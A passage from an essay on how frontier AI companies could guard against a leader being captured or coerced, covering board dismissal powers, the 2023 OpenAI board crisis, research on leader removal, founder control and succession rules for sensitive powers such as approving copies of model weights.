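According to loops, the rules before the offering required the company to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. This is one of the trust's less noticed rights, but it may be the most useful against capture. A captured executive might disguise the theft of a model as a business deal, and the rule would require the company to tell trustees he didn't appoint about the deal beforehand. The agreement that governs the trust was not public in early October, so outsiders couldn't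 check what else it allowed the trustees to do.

The table compares the five developers. The times do not include how long the people with the power to act would take to agree to use it, which could be much longer.

| Developer | Who could dismiss the leader | How fast | What could prevent or reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | Class B shareholders | Only when Musk consents | Musk's own votes |
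| Meta | The board | Within days | Zuckerberg's power to replace directors |
| Anthropic | The board, most of which the trust elects | Within days | A vacant trust seat, or founders and employees acting together |
| OpenAI | The board | Within days | Pressure from staff and investors |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's chief executive | The same day | Alphabet's board or founders |

### When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

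OpenAI has shown how far formal power can differ from real power. On Friday 17 November 2023, its board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors of a non-profit controlled the company at the time, and its investors could not vote them out, so the decision was formally final.

The board made the company's head of technology interim chief executive, then replaced her with an outsider before the weekend was over. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, offered Altman a job. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

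The employees had motives besides loyalty to Altman. Many were about to sell some of their shares at a high price and would have received much less if the company had collapsed. The board had also told them very little. Fortune mentions reports that safety concerns contributed to the dismissal, but OpenAI said in 2024 that an outside law firm had attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns.

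Nothing suggests that an outsider controlled Altman. But a board that had discovered its chief executive was being blackmailed would have faced the same employees and investor, and might have found it even harder to explain firing him. It couldn't announce that criminals were threatening his children. If it said only that it had lost confidence in him, his colleagues might well rally round him and bring him back while he was still under someone else's control.

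A board could prepare for this by agreeing in advance that a few respected employees, and perhaps a representative of the largest investor, may see the evidence in confidence and tell everyone else whether they found it convincing. It could also begin with a temporary suspension on full pay, which staff would find easier to accept than a dismissal.

The employees' power to overrule the board was a safeguard as well as a defect. If an outsider had captured a majority of that small board and used it to dismiss an honest chief executive, the same revolt would have defeated the outsider. Staff can make a board's mistakes harder to carry out, whether or not anyone has coerced the directors.

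This check would weaken if AI systems replaced most of the staff. A board could then remove a captured leader more easily, but a captured board could also remove an honest one.

### What happens when a leader disappears

It is hard to measure how much a leader matters because leaders rarely leave at random. If a company does badly after its chief executive resigns, the resignation may have caused the trouble, or she may have resigned because she saw it coming. So researchers have looked for events that remove a leader for reasons unrelated to the organisation's performance.

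In *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon matched Danish companies' accounts with records of when their chief executives were in hospital. This let them compare each company's results under the same chief executive between years when she was at work and years when she was away for some time. Profitability and investment fell when the chief executive was in hospital. The effect was larger in growing companies and in industries that depend on highly skilled staff, and both descriptions fit AI laboratories.

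A struggling company might still make its chief executive ill, rather than the other way round. But performance didn't suffer in the same way when other senior executives were hospitalised, which counts against that explanation because trouble at the company would presumably have put them under stress too. Most of the companies were far smaller than a frontier AI developer, which has more people who can cover for an absent leader.

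In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared successful and failed assassination attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004. A country where someone tries to kill the leader is probably already unstable, but whether the attempt succeeds is largely a matter of chance, so the comparison helps separate the effect of the leader's death from the effect of the instability. Countries whose autocrat was assassinated were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy than countries whose autocrat survived an attempt. Assassinations of democratic leaders had no such effect on their countries' institutions.

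That comparison measures the difference between successful and failed attempts, so it can't separate the effect of killing an autocrat from the effect of frightening one. An autocrat who survives may become more repressive, which would increase the measured difference.

Both studies support the idea that one person can change an organisation's course, and the assassinations suggest that this is most true where other institutions don't constrain the leader. Neither study is direct evidence about capture. A captured leader stays in her post and may run the company as well as ever, except in the one respect her controller cares about. To measure the effect of capture in the same way, researchers would need to know which leaders were under someone's control.

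### One owner or several

A founder with a majority of the votes can protect a company from some kinds of capture. A hostile investor can't buy enough shares to replace the board, and shareholders who are losing money can't force the founder to give in to a government. Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests, and some shareholders might have wanted to reverse its refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms. Its business partners Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting shares, so they would have had little formal power to do so.

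There is some evidence that founder control doesn't hurt investors. According to Lichtenberg, the finance professor Jay Ritter found that technology companies with dual-class shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not have caused the difference, because the founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to insist on control. These returns also don't measure the risk of coercion.

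The same independence lets a founder ignore good advice. According to Ya Libnan, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who tried to raise such issues. If a majority owner began to act on a blackmailer's instructions, shareholders who noticed something odd would be no better able to stop him.

Officials also have more ways to put pressure on a leader who owns several businesses. In 2024 Musk publicly defied Brazilian court orders to suspend accounts on his social network X, which was not then part of SpaceX. Washington Technology recounts that Brazil's Supreme Court froze the assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and that the authorities eventually took $3.3 million from Starlink and X. The court was enforcing its orders, and it had reason to see the companies as connected. But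 SpaceX now warns investors that it may face similar seizures, whether or not they are lawful. A government could likewise put pressure on an AI developer through its owner's other companies.

Dividing control among several directors makes it harder for an outsider to take over a company, but he may only need to stop the board from acting. Suppose he has captured the chief executive, who sits on a board of seven, and that dismissing the chief executive takes four votes. If each of the other six directors has an independent 70 per cent chance of finding the evidence convincing, the board has a 74 per cent chance of dismissing the chief executive. That chance falls to 53 per cent if the outsider also controls one of the six, and to 24 per cent if he controls two. He would need four directors to make the board do what he wanted, but three, including the chief executive, would usually be enough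 to prevent the dismissal.

A board that nobody can remove has its own problems. Fortune quotes a critic of the independent board at Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker then owned by Unilever, complaining that its members could do as much damage to Unilever as they liked and that nobody could easily remove them. Anthropic's trustees at least serve one-year terms, which gives their fellow trustees a regular chance to vote out anyone who has begun to behave strangely.

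A company can get some of the benefits of both a strong founder and a strong board, because the useful part of founder control can be separated from the dangerous part. A founder needs a voting majority to stop a hostile takeover or keep the company's purpose from changing, but he doesn't need the power to veto his own suspension or copy the model's weights by himself. The company could count his votes on mergers and elections but exclude them when deciding whether someone is coercing him.

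### Planning the succession

A company that removes its leader needs someone to take over, but a rule that passes all the leader's powers to one deputy would invite the kind of plot that Gorbachev faced in 1991.

The board should name at least two deputies in writing, in order of succession, before anybody needs them. OpenAI had two interim chief executives in a single weekend, which shows how badly an improvised handover can go. The deputies and their colleagues have to know the order, but the company has no reason to publish it.

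The leader and the deputies shouldn't all travel together or spend long periods in the same place. A plane crash could kill them all, and a government could detain them all at one conference. At least one deputy should stay outside any country where the others could be stopped from leaving. This is inconvenient for a small group that prefers to make decisions in person, but it only has to apply to the first two or three people in the order of succession.

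The company should also test the handover before an emergency such as a kidnapping forces one. Once or twice a year, the leader could take a week's holiday and be unreachable while a deputy runs the company. The test may reveal that the deputy's login doesn't work, that a supplier takes instructions only from the leader, or that an engineer still asks the leader's permission by private message.

Powers that are dangerous in the wrong hands should not pass to the new leader at once. The division could look like this:

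| Power | What happens when the leader can't act |
|---|---|
| Paying staff, signing ordinary contracts, speaking for the company | The first deputy takes over immediately |
| Pausing a dangerous model | No change, because the deputies can already do it |
| Approving copies of the weights or the removal of safeguards | The leader's approval lapses until the board names a new approver |
| Hiring or dismissing approvers and security staff | Frozen for 30 days unless the board agrees |
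| The leader's own logins and keys | Cancelled and never passed on |
| A founder's controlling votes | Follow the split among other shareholders |

Founders often neglect succession. If a majority owner is in a coma or has been kidnapped, a relative with a power of attorney may be able to vote his shares, and an outsider could threaten that relative instead. Anthropic already has a version of a better rule. If most of its founders can't agree, their special share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. A company with one controlling founder could have his shares vote the same way whenever he can't act freely, so that nobody gains his votes by removing him.

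A rule that freezes sensitive powers can cause problems if the company needs them during a crisis, for example to move a model's weights because of a fire or an attack on a data centre. The board should therefore be able to lift the freeze quickly, with the consent of people in different places, but the deputy shouldn't be able to lift it alone.

The board also needs to choose the deputies itself. Chief executives usually have a lot of influence over who succeeds them, which is reasonable when they know their colleagues best. But a chief executive who has been under someone's control for two years may have appointed potential successors on that person's instructions. If the board learns he was captured, it should review every senior appointment he made in that time before letting any of those people take over.
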